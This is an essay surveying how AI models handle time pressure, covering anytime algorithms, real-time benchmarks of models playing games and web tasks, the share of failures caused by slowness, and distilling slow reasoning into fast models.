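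*An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (Dean and Boddy, 1988) describes a robot beside a conveyor belt. A partition hides part of the belt, and someone behind it puts down objects at irregular intervals. The robot must identify each object before the object reaches the end of the belt. The longer the robot studies the camera image, the more likely it is to be right, but the time it has for each object varies because sometimes one comes past the partition and sometimes several come together.

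An ordinary program works badly in this situation because it returns nothing until it finishes. Dean and Boddy proposed programs they named anytime algorithms, which can stop at any moment and return the best answer so far, and whose answers improve with time. They drew a curve of answer quality against time for each program. If the curves flatten, the robot should always spend its next moment on the object whose answer will improve most. For example, if another half-second would raise its confidence about a bolt from 90% to 92% and about a washer from 60% to 70%, it should look at the washer.

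A typical reasoning model is not an anytime algorithm, because stopping it halfway gives you notes and no answer unless its developers have trained it to work under time pressure. Dean and Boddy called this pattern one-shot improvement. It works well when the time available hardly varies, because a designer can match the program to that time. A reasoning model's effort setting has the same limitation, since somebody has to choose it before knowing how long the situation will last.

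Around 1990, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed a way to calculate when a system should stop computing. They defined the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the decision minus the loss caused by the delay. A system should continue only while that value is positive.

Suppose a system decides correctly 60% of the time if it acts at once, 80% after 2 seconds of thought and 90% after 8 seconds. Suppose too that the chance to act can vanish at any moment, and that the probability of still having it after *t* seconds is e^(−*t*/5). That is 67% after 2 seconds and 20% after 8. The system succeeds if it decides correctly and still has the chance to act, so

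success = quality of decision × e^(−*t*/5)

The table gives the result for the original machine and for two faster ones that do the same thinking in less time.

| Amount of thinking | Quality of decision | Success, original machine | Success, 4 times faster | Success, 20 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 seconds on the original machine | 80% | 54% | 72% | 78% |
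| 8 seconds on the original machine | 90% | 18% | 60% | 83% |

On the original machine, it is best to act at once. A little thought is best on the machine that is 4 times faster, and long thought is best on the fastest machine. Short thought becomes better than acting at once when the machine is about 1.4 times faster than the original, and long thought becomes better than short thought at about 10 times. The chance to act shrinks at a rate of 20% per second, so thinking helps only while it improves the decision faster than that. On the original machine, thinking improves the decision by about 14% per second at first and by 2% per second later. Both rates are 20 times higher on a machine 20 times faster.

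Slowing the world down by a factor of 20 would have the same effect as making the system 20 times faster, because the effect depends on time pressure, which is how quickly the situation changes relative to how quickly the system can act. This helps experimenters, who can't make GPT-6 Astra 20 times faster but can easily slow down a game.

Weighing up every step of a system's thinking in this way also takes time. For that reason, Russell and Subramanian turned from single decisions to the design of the whole program in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). AI researchers had mostly aimed for programs that eventually return what would have been the best action when they started. A chess program of this kind picks the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Russell and Subramanian called an agent bounded-optimal if its program does as well as any program could on the same machine and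 in the same environment.

In the table, the bounded-optimal program for the slow machine doesn't reason at all, while the one for the fastest machine reasons at length. The programs in Brooks's robots, which worked without models, may similarly have been close to the best for the computers of the 1980s. If so, we could infer little from them about the best programs for today's computers.

### Late answers and wrong answers

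Call-centre software has to stop recording while a customer reads out a card number. If the model that controls the recorder takes two seconds to respond, the recording will contain two seconds of card number even though the model made the right decision. *StreamDecisionBench* (Lin and Wang, 2026) tests models on eight scenarios like this, including an assembly station and a set of slides controlled by voice. The software keeps applying the model's latest answer until a new one arrives, and the score is the share of time that the answer being applied is correct.

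If each answer arrives before the correct decision changes again, a simple formula comes close to that score:

share of time correct ≈ accuracy without a clock × (1 − number of changes × delay / total time)

GPT-6 Astra at low effort was almost always right but took 2.35 seconds. Jev, a commercial model that picks from a list of options and writes no text, took a tenth as long but was wrong more than a third of the time. When the situation updates every 8 seconds, a new correct decision begins about 23 times in a 480-second scenario. Astra's answers are therefore out of date for 23 × 2.35 seconds, or 11% of the time. The formula gives Astra a score of 89% and Jev 62%, both close to what Lin and Wang measured.

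| | GPT-6 Astra, low effort | Jev |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a clock | 99.9% | 62.4% |
| Typical response time | 2.35 s | 0.23 s |
| Share of time correct, updates every 8 seconds | 87.5% | 61.6% |
| Average score, updates every 0.5 to 8 seconds | 49.5% | 58.5% |

Across all speeds, Astra loses 47% of the time to outdated answers and almost none to wrong ones, so faster chips would fix most of its problems. Faster chips would barely help Jev, which loses 35% of the time to wrong answers.

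Jev's lead in the last row depends on how Lin and Wang took the average. They gave the range from half a second to one second as much weight as the range from four seconds to eight. If every second counts equally, Astra leads. The scenarios are also artificial. They spell out the rules for every decision, which partly explains why Astra was right 99.9% of the time.

### One hundred games at adjustable speed

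For most failures, it is harder to tell whether the model was too slow or made a mistake. A model that loses a video game may have responded too late, or it may have misread the screen or misunderstood the controls. *GYM-ANYTHING-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) separated these two kinds of failure by running the same games at different speeds.

Coding agents built 100 small games. In one, the player enters a code by clicking the keys of an on-screen keyboard that keeps rotating in three dimensions. At the hardest level, the code has eight characters, and the 32 small keys change direction unpredictably. To prove that each game could be won, the agent that built it also wrote a program that won by reading the game's hidden state and using the ordinary mouse and keyboard controls. Other agents then checked the games for faults, including any trick that would let a player avoid acting in real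 time.

Each game can run live, run slowly, or pause until the player's next action. Each also has a twin version that has the same goal and controls but doesn't require speed. In the keyboard game's twin, the keys stay still while the player decides.

At the hardest level and extra-high effort, GPT-6 Astra passed 9% of the games live. It passed 17% when the games ran 4 times slower, 48% at 16 times slower, 57% at 64 times slower and 75% when they paused. It also passed 66% of the twins. The average live attempt took 7.2 minutes and cost $4.50, which works out to $50 for each game passed.

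Models often need more than ten seconds to choose an action. In a game running 64 times slower, ten seconds of thought takes only 0.16 seconds of game time, about as long as a person takes to react. Astra still scored 18 points less than when the game paused. Aggarwal and Welleck suggest that some games stay hard for it as long as anything keeps moving. But a paused game also returns three to six pictures in sequence, so the model can see which way things are moving, while a running game returns one. Some of the 18 points may therefore come from better information rather than extra time.

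The slowed games also give a rough idea of what faster chips would achieve. A tenfold speed-up like Xiaomi's lies between the 4-times and 16-times settings, so it might lift Astra to between 17% and 48%. To match the 64-times setting, Astra would have to write about 3,000 tokens a second and read screenshots 64 times faster.

More reasoning effort helped only when the game gave the model time to use it.

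| | Low effort | Extra-high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Live | 8% | 9% |
| 64 times slower | 42% | 57% |
| Paused | 58% | 75% |

The worked example shows this pattern. In live play, extra thinking led to one more win per hundred games, which could easily be chance, while with the games paused it led to 17 more.

How much the lack of time matters depends on the model's ability. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 5% of the live games and 57% of their paused twins, so it too failed mostly for lack of time. The small open model Qwen3.8-27B passed 1% of the live games and 2% of the twins, so a faster chip would hardly have helped it. GPT-6 Luna, a cheap model from OpenAI, was in between, passing 6% of the live games and 30% of the twins on average over all five difficulty levels. In games where the player normally has to discover how things work, giving Luna written rules raised its live score from 11% to 16%.

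Aggarwal and Welleck have only a small human comparison. One of them played 20 of the games, each for the first time, and won nine in an average of 2.2 minutes. With so few games, that person's true success rate could be anywhere from about 23% to 68%, but even 23% is well above Astra's 9%.

### Writing a program to do the fast part

In these tests the model had to make every move itself. Aggarwal and Welleck then let it write and run code, which could take screenshots and operate the mouse and keyboard between the model's responses. Astra's score rose from 9% to 31% on the live games but only from 66% to 74% on the twins, so code helped mainly by saving time.

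In the keyboard game, Astra wrote a script that found each moving key by comparing the screen with stored images and clicked it within 200 milliseconds. In a safe-opening game with turning gears, its script followed a mark on each gear, estimated the gear's speed, and released the clutch when the mark was due to reach the right angle. A similar script for balancing a ball on a tilting board tracked the ball correctly but lost.

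Premise 5 of the argument from speed was that a general system can't get round its delay by building fast specialised systems. Here a slow general model built one during the task, without human help. Reasoning effort also became useful again, because the thinking went into the program and no longer delayed each move. With code, Astra passed 14% at low effort and 31% at extra-high. Luna, a weaker programmer, went from 1% to 5%.

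The 31% is still far below the 75% that Astra achieved with the games paused. A script needs something it can reliably detect in an image, and the model has to anticipate the situations the script will face. The games also let a player try again after failing, so a model can lose the first round while it writes its program, which it couldn't safely do while driving a car.

### Charging time by the token

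A response may be slow because the model writes too much or because the server runs it slowly. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes in *REALTIME-BENCH*, using 30 tasks that imitate websites and 20 games. In one web task, the agent has to win an auction before it closes without bidding more than $3,600. In one game, it steers a snake towards five apples. Every second, the model receives a screenshot and a list of the things it can click.

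Tang and colleagues ran the tasks on three clocks. The wall clock counts the actual delay, and the paused clock counts none. The token clock charges a fixed amount of time for everything the model writes:

delay in seconds = tokens written / 64

A model that writes 320 tokens before it acts therefore acts five seconds late, whether its server took two seconds or twenty. (The Real-Time Reasoning Gym, an earlier set of text-based games, also charges by the token.)

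The table shows the share of tasks that each of six models passed at low effort. The wall-clock figures are averages of three runs. One task is worth two points, so small differences mean little.

| Model | Wall clock | Token clock | Paused clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27% | 54% | 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18% | 34% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15% | 44% | 62% |
| GPT-Realtime-2 | 15% | 22% | 16% |
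| Kimi K3 | 13% | 24% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 13% | 2% | 22% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash loses only 6 points when each token it writes advances the clock, and another 27 when the real delay counts. It writes little enough to keep up, and its main problem is the time the service takes to read the screenshot and respond. Kimi K3 loses 36 points to the time its tokens take and 11 more to the real delay, so it needs to write less or faster. When the token clock allowed 128 tokens a second instead of 64, Kimi K3's score rose to 58%.

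GPT-Realtime-2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live are built for quick conversation. They score about as well as most of the other models on the wall clock, but all four ordinary models beat them on the token clock, where a fast server is no advantage. Even with the clock paused, neither passes more than 22% of the tasks, so better judgement would help them more than faster responses would.

The token clock assumes that large and small models take the same time to produce a token. Larger models usually take longer per token, so the token clock gives them a better score than they could get in real use.

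On the paused clock, all six models did better at high effort than at low. Tang and colleagues call the effect of effort under time pressure mixed, but in their wall-clock averages, six of the nine models they ran at both settings did worse at high effort, and the other three gained less than 1.5 points. In Gomoku, a game of placing five stones in a row, Gemini 3.8 Flash's reasoning mentioned that it had ten seconds to move. The model then rechecked the coordinates for 1,501 tokens and 12.5 seconds and ran out of time, so the later checks had a negative value of computation.

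### A fast model that did badly

GPT-6 Astra at high effort did best of the 12 models tested on the wall clock. It passed about 43% of the tasks, and passed 36% of them in all three runs, although it took about 4 seconds per decision. Jev was the quickest, at 0.47 seconds per decision, but it passed only 12% of the tasks, and 8% in all three runs.

The comparison is a little unfair to Jev. It can't read screenshots, so it attempted only the 30 web tasks, but its percentages seem to be shares of all 50 tasks, since they don't otherwise work out to whole numbers of tasks. It passed about 20% of the web tasks. Astra passed 52% of them but took more than eight times as long over each decision.

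Tang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra read the records of the failed runs and assign each failure one main cause. The three models without an adjustable effort setting, including Jev, almost never failed by thinking too long. But in 26% of their failures, they acted when they should have waited, or the reverse, which was at least twice the share among the other models.

### People won the games and lost on the websites

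Tang and colleagues also paid 27 people to try the tasks, with five attempts at each. In the games, people succeeded 72% of the time and the best model 32%. On the websites, people succeeded 7% of the time and the best model 52%.

The games mostly reward quick reactions. Anyone can see what to do when a snake is about to hit a wall, and people acted every 0.87 seconds on average. The models took between 2.9 and 11.1 seconds, so the snake had often hit the wall by the time they turned it.

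The web tasks depend more on rules. In one, the agent has to close the booking pages of cancelled cruises while the orders keep changing. Tang and colleagues think the models did better than people because they take in detailed instructions quickly and already know how such websites work. Slow reading can't fully explain the people's poor results, since they could study the instructions for as long as they liked before starting the clock. They were also unfamiliar with these websites, and an experienced booking clerk would probably have done much better than 7%.

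Over all 50 tasks, the people's success rate works out to about 33%, ten percentage points below Astra's. Acting four times as often was a decisive advantage in the games but helped very little on the websites.

### When an opponent is also thinking

In a contest, a slow player gives the opponent extra moves. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scaling*, had language models fight one another in a war game on a map of hexagons, where each side sees only part of the field. In one version the players took turns with no time limit, and in the other both sides moved whenever they were ready. Most of the models date from 2025. The win rates in the two versions aren't strictly comparable because some of the entrants were different.

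| Model | Matches won, taking turns | Matches won, real time |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 100% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 81% | 62% |
| GLM-4.6 | 71% | 75% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 50% | 42% |
| Qwen3-30B, ordinary version | 23% | 73% |
| Kimi-K2, ordinary version | 14% | 34% |

Kimi-K2-Thinking won every match when the players took turns but came 17th out of 18 in real time. The two versions of Qwen3-30B give the cleanest comparison because they have the same design and size. The reasoning version won more often when the players took turns, while the ordinary version won far more often in real time. The ordinary version averaged 492 moves a game and the reasoning version 95.

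GLM-4.6 did well in both versions, which Li and colleagues attribute partly to the fast servers it ran on. The non-reasoning Kimi-K2 did poorly in both, so removing reasoning isn't enough to make a model play well.

The best balance between speed and quality also depends on the contest. In *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters in simulated share trading and in the video game Street Fighter. To adjust a model's speed in small steps, they stored some of its layers at half a byte per parameter and the rest at one byte. The table shows the largest model's trading results.

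| Share of layers at half a byte | Response time | Return in one day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 801 ms | 23.1% |
| 20% | 713 ms | 26.5% |
| 40% | 623 ms | 12.9% |
| 60% | 558 ms | 0% |

A little compression helped because faster traders got better prices, but more compression made the model's decisions worse and eliminated the profit. A model half the size answered in about 390 milliseconds and lost money because its decisions were often wrong. A return of 26.5% a day is not a realistic expectation on a real exchange, where the fastest firms respond thousands of times sooner than any of these models. The simulation shows only which language model would do best against other language models.

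In Street Fighter, the winner was a model with 3 billion parameters that responded in 195 milliseconds. The smallest model responded in 142 milliseconds but did worse. A fighter needs about 200 milliseconds to complete a move, so the smallest model's extra speed didn't make up for its lower quality. In fast trading, there is no point at which responding faster stops helping.

### How much of the failure comes from slowness

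In Aggarwal and Welleck's test, pausing the games cut GPT-6 Astra's failures from 91 to 25, so lack of time explains up to 73% of the failures. This is an upper limit because the paused games also gave the model more pictures. Running the games 64 times slower, without the extra pictures, removed 53% of the failures. In Tang and colleagues' tasks, pausing removed 66% of Claude Opus 5's failures at high effort and 53% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Slowness therefore causes more than half of strong models' failures on tasks like these.

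Slowness causes a smaller share of failures in weaker models. Pausing the world removed about a quarter of Luna's failures, and the smallest models fail at nearly everything, whether they are fast or slow. If this pattern holds as models improve, slowness will cause a growing share of their remaining failures in real time.

The causes of individual failures suggest a smaller role for slowness. When GPT-6 Astra sorted the failed runs in Tang and colleagues' tasks by cause, it attributed 19% to over-long reasoning. Another 21% never finished, some because of slow servers. Most of the rest were errors such as clicking in the wrong place, missing a change on the screen or choosing the wrong moment to act. But these figures may understate the effect of slowness, because each failure got only one label and a slow agent has less time to notice and correct a misplaced click.

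All these tests also leave out things that matter in real work. The researchers picked tasks in which time runs short, so the results can't show how common such tasks are. Nobody trained the models for these games, whereas a company would train a robot for months on the job it would do. A mistake in a factory may also maim someone, while a mistake in a game only loses a round. Aggarwal and Welleck say they don't know whether progress on their small games would carry over to complete games or physical machines.

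The games are also harsher than most workplaces because their motion is harder to stop or predict. When the checking agents found that a player could stop the moving parts with a brake, or prepare every move in advance because the motion repeated, the builders removed the brake or made the motion irregular. That was right for a test of reactions, but factory engineers fit stop buttons, make the motion repeat and run the belt at a speed the operator can manage. Similarly, a call-centre agent who needs a moment asks the customer to hold. Slowing the belt is often much cheaper than buying a computer that runs the model 20 times faster, and in the worked example it would give the same rise in the best success rate, from 60% to 83%.

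## Can slow reasoning be trained into a fast model?

When a system can't be given more time to respond, as when driving in traffic, a developer can still have the slow thinking done earlier. A slow system works through thousands of examples in advance, and the developer trains a fast model to give the same answers immediately. Researchers call this distillation. Similarly, a learner driver has to think about every gear change at first, but a year later can change gear while talking.

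### How distillation works

The developer first collects questions, which don't need answers attached. The slow system, or teacher, answers each one and takes as long as it needs. The developer then throws out answers that look unreliable, for example because the teacher gave a different one on each attempt. Finally, the developer adjusts the fast model, or student, to make the teacher's outputs more probable. The adjustment reduces a quantity called the loss:

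loss = −Σ *q*(*y*) log *p*(*y*)

The sum runs over the possible outputs *y* to a question, and training averages it over all the questions. The teacher gives output *y* with probability *q*(*y*), and the student with probability *p*(*y*). If the teacher gives only one answer, the loss is −log *p* for that answer. The loss is 1.39 if the student has a 25% chance of giving that answer, and 0.11 if it has a 90% chance.

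How much time the student saves depends on its size and on what it copies. The table uses the earlier example of a model with 40 billion active parameters that needs 5 milliseconds per token, with an assumed 3,000 tokens of reasoning and 200 tokens of answer.

| Model | Tokens written | Time per token | Time to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 3,200 | 5 ms | 16 s |
| Student a tenth of the size, copies reasoning and answer | 3,200 | 0.5 ms | 1.6 s |
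| Student of the same size, copies only the answer | 200 | 5 ms | 1 s |
| Student a tenth of the size, copies only the answer | 200 | 0.5 ms | 0.1 s |

These times assume that reading memory is the only limit, so real student models would be slower. The last row is the most attractive but the hardest to achieve, because the student must do in 200 small steps what the teacher did in 3,200 large ones.

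### Chess without search

Chess is the clearest case because ratings measure a player's strength and researchers can easily switch off the slow part, the search through possible future moves.

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program from 2017, distils its own search into its network while it learns. At each move of a practice game, the network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning. A search then follows hundreds of continuations, concentrating on those that look best. If the search spends 60% of its visits on one move, training pushes the network towards giving that move a probability of 60% without searching. The network also learns to predict who will win. As the network improves, it guides the search better, and the search results become better training data.

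AlphaZero still searches when it plays a game. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tried to do without search. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine, spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning, which would have taken a single processor 24 years. They then trained a 270-million-parameter network to predict the estimates. To choose a move, the network rates each legal move and plays the one with the highest rating, without searching through possible replies.

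In fast games against people on Lichess, the network earned a grandmaster-level rating of 2895. Memorization can't explain this, since nearly every game soon reaches a position that wasn't in the training data. The network is a compact substitute for the impossibly large table that a universal plan for chess would need, and it is right often enough to beat strong players.

However, the same network rated only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: people resign hopeless positions while programs play on, the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and programs exploit the network's occasional tactical mistakes more effectively. They also ran a tournament that shows what search adds.

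| System | Rating without search | Rating with search |
|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' network, and its teacher Stockfish | 2299 | 2711 |
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero, an open-source successor to AlphaZero | 2418 | 2858 |

Search adds between 410 and 480 points in all three rows. With a gap of that size, the player without search would score 6% to 9% against the one with it, counting a draw as half a win.

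The network also had trouble finishing games. When several moves win, it rates them all at nearly 100%, and since it has no memory of its earlier moves, it may switch between plans until the game is drawn. Ruoss and colleagues fixed this by calling Stockfish, which does search, whenever the top five moves all rated above 99%, so the "searchless" player did use some search in winning positions.

Ruoss and colleagues call their models impractically slow for computer tournaments, even without search. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, and the network reads 79 tokens for each. At two operations per parameter per token, choosing a move takes about 1.3 trillion operations, or 13 seconds on a processor that does 100 billion a second. But the network can rate all 30 moves at once, so an AI chip that does 4 quadrillion operations a second could in principle finish in under a millisecond.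 Distillation replaced a long sequence of small steps with a large amount of work that such chips can do in parallel.

### Students that still write out their reasoning

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, made distillation of reasoning popular in January 2025. Its model R1 had 671 billion parameters, of which it used 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek collected about 800,000 of its outputs, most of them with full reasoning, and trained six smaller open models on them. On the 2024 AIME mathematics contest, R1 solved 79.8% of the problems on a single attempt. Of the smaller models, the one with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6%, the one with 7 billion solved 55.5%, and the one with 1.5 billion solved 28.9%. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a much larger model without this training, solved 9.3%.

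DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-parameter model by trial and error, without a teacher model, and reached only 47%. For a model of that size, copying a strong reasoner worked better and took less computation.

These students have fewer parameters than R1 but still generate long chains of reasoning. For a single user, the 32-billion-parameter student is hardly faster than R1, since it reads 32 billion parameters per token instead of 37 billion. Its advantage is much larger on a busy server, where different users' tokens use nearly all of R1's experts. The 7-billion-parameter student reads about a fifth as many parameters per token as R1 but fails more than twice as many problems.

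### Students that answer immediately

A student model can also skip the reasoning. In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) used Llama-2-70B as both teacher and student. As teacher, it followed a slow method, such as rephrasing the question before answering it or rewriting it to remove somebody's misleading opinion. Yu and colleagues kept only the final answers, filtered them for consistency, and trained the model to give them directly.

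| Task | Answering directly | Slow method | After distillation | Tokens, slow method | Tokens, after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of words | 30% | 45% | 98% | 42 | 26 |
| Tracking whether a coin is heads up | 56% | 77% | 76% | 112 | 50 |
| Trivia with a misleading opinion attached | 52% | 76% | 81% | 147 | 56 |
| Judging which of two answers people prefer | 32% | 49% | 58% | 2,118 | 4 |
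| School mathematics | 8% | 53% | 7% | 270 | 18 |

On the first four tasks, the student roughly matched or beat its teacher with fewer tokens. On the judging task, it generated 4 tokens, compared with 2,118 for the slow method.

A student can beat its teacher because the filter removes many of the teacher's mistakes. On the last-letters task, the student reached 98% with the filter and 87.5% without it. Part of the gain does not come from slow reasoning. When Yu and colleagues trained the model on its own filtered direct answers, its accuracy rose from 30% to 69.5%, probably because it had practised the task.

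The training failed on school mathematics, where the student scored 7%. The teacher's answers were right only 57% of the time, but their errors can't explain so low a score, since a student that had copied the teacher would have scored close to 57%. These problems need several calculations, each using the result of the one before, and the student couldn't write down the intermediate numbers.

### What models can do without written reasoning

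Llama-2 dates from 2023, and later models can do much more without writing out their reasoning. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, a set of experiments from December 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave models 907 fairly easy competition math problems and had them answer with only a number. The small Claude Haiku 3, from early 2024, got 10% right. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, got 37%, and Opus 4.5, from that November, got 45%. With up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning, Opus 4.5 got 91%, about twice its score without any.

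Greenblatt also found that adding meaningless text after the problem, such as the numbers from 1 to 300, raised Opus 4.5's score from 45% to 51%. Repeating the problem five times worked equally well. The extra tokens give the model more room for parallel calculation, and they add very little time because the model reads them with the prompt. GPT-5.6 Sol reads a few hundred extra tokens in less than a hundredth of a second, while writing 300 tokens at 50 a second takes six seconds.

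Questions that chain facts together test dependent steps more directly. For example, answering "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" takes two steps, since Tesla died at 86 and element 86 is radon. Greenblatt reports results on such questions in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (January 2026).

| Model | Two steps | Three steps | Four steps |
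|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 10% | 4% | Near chance |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 31% | 7% | Near chance |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 60% | 34% | Near chance |

Gemini 3 Pro's figures are slightly uncertain because Google doesn't let users switch off the model's reasoning, and Greenblatt had to work around that. Progress was uneven, since Opus 4 beat the newer Opus 4.5 on these questions.

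If each step failed independently, a model that got 60% on two steps would get 46% on three and 36% on four. Gemini did worse than that, which suggests it was running out of layers in which to look up the next fact. But part of the difficulty is remembering the facts. When Greenblatt put tables of all the facts into the prompt and repeated the problem, Opus 4.5 answered every two-step and three-step question correctly and more than 75% of the four-step ones.

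Models also did better at adding up several separate facts than at chaining the same number of facts, which is expected if parallel work is easier for them than serial work. In January 2023, the researcher Leo Gao suggested that models would keep struggling to combine facts without written reasoning. His test was to add uranium's atomic number to Euler's age at death. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each got it right all 128 times.

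### Reasoning in hidden states

Developers can train a language model to reason in numbers rather than words, a middle option between answering immediately and writing everything out. Before a model chooses a token, it computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Normally it reduces that state to one token and starts the next step from that token. With this training, it passes the hidden state itself to the next step. A hidden state can carry much more information than a token, so the model may need fewer steps.

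Training usually begins with written reasoning. The developer replaces the written steps with hidden states a few at a time, and may then teach the model to skip layers or steps that contribute little. On the school mathematics problems that Llama-2's student failed on, models trained this way have nearly matched models that write out their reasoning, while running about 20 times faster and producing about 92% fewer tokens.

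Reasoning in hidden states keeps some of the sequential steps that answer-only distillation removes, which is probably why it works better for mathematics. It is still slower than answering immediately, and people can't read it to find out why the model went wrong.

### Deciding first and explaining afterwards

Reasoning can improve a fast model even if the model never reasons before it acts. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (September 2026), Lin, Zhou and colleagues at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto tested this by training a model with about 7 billion parameters to look at the road and give a navigation command. One version wrote its reasoning before the command, while another wrote the command first and then an explanation. A car using the second version could act on the command immediately and skip the explanation.

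The table gives F1 scores, which penalise both missed and mistaken commands. The three rows show the same model after increasing amounts of training for driving.

| Earlier training | No reasoning | Reasoning first | Command first |
|---|---|---|---|
| General vision and language | 63.7% | 68.9% | – |
| General driving | 70.4% | 69.1% | – |
| Driving around specific objects | 73.5% | 72.1% | 74.5% |

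Reasoning before giving a command improved the weakest model's score by 5 points and made the two stronger models slightly worse. The version that gave the command before explaining it did best, even though it based the command on only the image and the instructions. Lin and colleagues think that learning to explain its commands improved how the model represents the scene.

They also tested how much the written reasoning affects the command. A model that reasons first follows what it has written, including any mistakes. When they replaced the model's reasoning with unrelated text, its score fell from 72% to 12%. When they kept its description of the scene but randomly switched the directions in it, the score was 17%.

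The command-first and reasoning-first versions were trained differently, so the order of writing may not explain the whole difference. In a cleaner comparison, a model trained on an equal mixture of both scored 71.7% when it reasoned first and 74.0% when it gave the command first. The method also worked for a simulated robot arm, which completed 62.0% of its tasks with no reasoning, 67.1% with reasoning first, and 69.2% with the command first.

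These differences are 2 or 3 points, and better reasoning can reverse them. When Lin and colleagues trained the model on shorter, better organised reasoning, the reasoning-first version planned paths with an average error of 1.74 metres, against 1.80 for the decide-first version trained on the ordinary reasoning. They recommend deciding first mainly because such reasoning is expensive to produce. Deciding first removes the wait and didn't reduce accuracy, which is enough for a system with a deadline. However, all the tasks were short, and a robot planning an afternoon's work might still need to reason first.

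### Training a model against the clock

The models in the previous section's real-time games had learned to reason in environments that pause while they think. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tried training a model in environments that keep running while it thinks. In November 2026 they published results for Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model, on versions of two old video games. In Frogger, a frog has to cross several lanes of traffic without being hit. In Snake, a growing snake has to eat five pieces of food without hitting a wall, a boulder or itself.

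The game advances one step each time the model generates a set number of tokens, whether or not it has chosen a move. Schneider and colleagues tested intervals from 400 tokens down to 50. At 500 tokens a second, a plausible speed for such a small model, 50 tokens take a tenth of a second.

They used reinforcement learning, in which the model plays each game several times and training makes the choices in its better attempts more likely. This differs from distillation because there is no teacher to copy. They added three techniques:

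1. The model trains in games that keep moving while it thinks, so it learns that a late move is a wasted one.
2. Each new state of the game enters the model's text as soon as it occurs, even in the middle of a line of reasoning. If a car appears while the frog is planning its route, the model can change the plan.
3. Training starts slowly and speeds up. The game first allows 1,600 tokens per step, and the interval shrinks every 40 training steps until it reaches its target at step 640. For a target of 50 tokens, each reduction is about 20%.

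The next table shows the share of the possible reward that the model earned in Snake as the techniques were added one at a time. The familiar tasks are new layouts of three versions of the game that the model had practised. The unfamiliar task is a version it had never played, in which it must eat numbered pieces of food in order.

| Training | Familiar, 200 tokens | Familiar, 100 | Familiar, 50 | Unfamiliar, 200 | Unfamiliar, 100 | Unfamiliar, 50 |
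|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game waits for the model | 16% | 3% | 2% | 17% | 2% | 1% |
| Game keeps moving | 56% | 54% | 55% | 57% | 56% | 52% |
| Plus new states during reasoning | 94% | 57% | 60% | 67% | 56% | 57% |
| Plus gradual speeding up | 94% | 90% | 85% | 89% | 73% | 60% |

Training in a moving game made the largest difference, about 48 points on average. Seeing new states during reasoning helped most at 200 tokens, when the model had time to use them. Speeding up gradually helped most on familiar tasks under time pressure. On the unfamiliar task at 50 tokens, the last two techniques together added only 8 points.

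Schneider and colleagues also recorded why the models failed in an unfamiliar version of Frogger, where the frog must cross the road and return to its starting square. One rival model had trained with the game paused, and another had a fixed budget that forced it to move before each step of the game.

| Model | Won, 400 tokens | Won, 200 | Won, 100 | Won, 50 | Failures at 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
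| Trained with the game paused | 49% | 8% | 0.3% | 0% | All from acting too late |
| Fixed budget | 97% | 28% | 27% | 24% | All from bad moves |
| All three techniques | 95% | 92% | 88% | 69% | 19% of games too late, 12% bad moves |

The fixed-budget model always moved in time but often chose bad moves, because it did the same amount of reasoning on an empty road as on a crowded one. The model trained with all three techniques learned when reasoning longer was worth the risk, so nobody had to choose an effort setting for it in advance.

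They also trained a purely reactive version that wrote no reasoning. It never slowed down under pressure, but the reasoning model matched or beat it at every speed, including 50 tokens per step, and earned 33% more reward on average on the familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, the reactive version's reward fell by 28%, while neither of the models trained to reason under time limits lost more than 10%.

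This is evidence that reasoning can still be useful when time is short. It also suggests that some of the failures of large models in real-time games come from training without time limits, and that faster chips aren't the only remedy. However, the reactive model used for comparison was the same language model with its reasoning removed. An ordinary program could plan a route across a board of 60 squares in well under a millisecond, so the result doesn't show that a reasoning model beats the best specialised system.

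Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that they measured time in tokens and tested one small model on simple two-dimensional games. They also note that speeding up gradually requires control of the clock, which nobody has in the physical world. That may matter less than it seems, because robot developers already do much of their training in simulators, where they can set the speed.

### Where distillation reaches its limits

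A distilled model may have learned every fact it needs to answer a question and still fail to combine them. For *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers trained models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts and then asked questions that required combining two facts. Without written reasoning, the models failed when both facts were new, although they could succeed when one was new and they had learned the other earlier. Suppose a firm trains a model on records of which supplier makes each part and which port each supplier ships from. The model may instantly name a part's supplier or a supplier's port, but fail to name the port a part comes from unless it can write down the supplier's name first.

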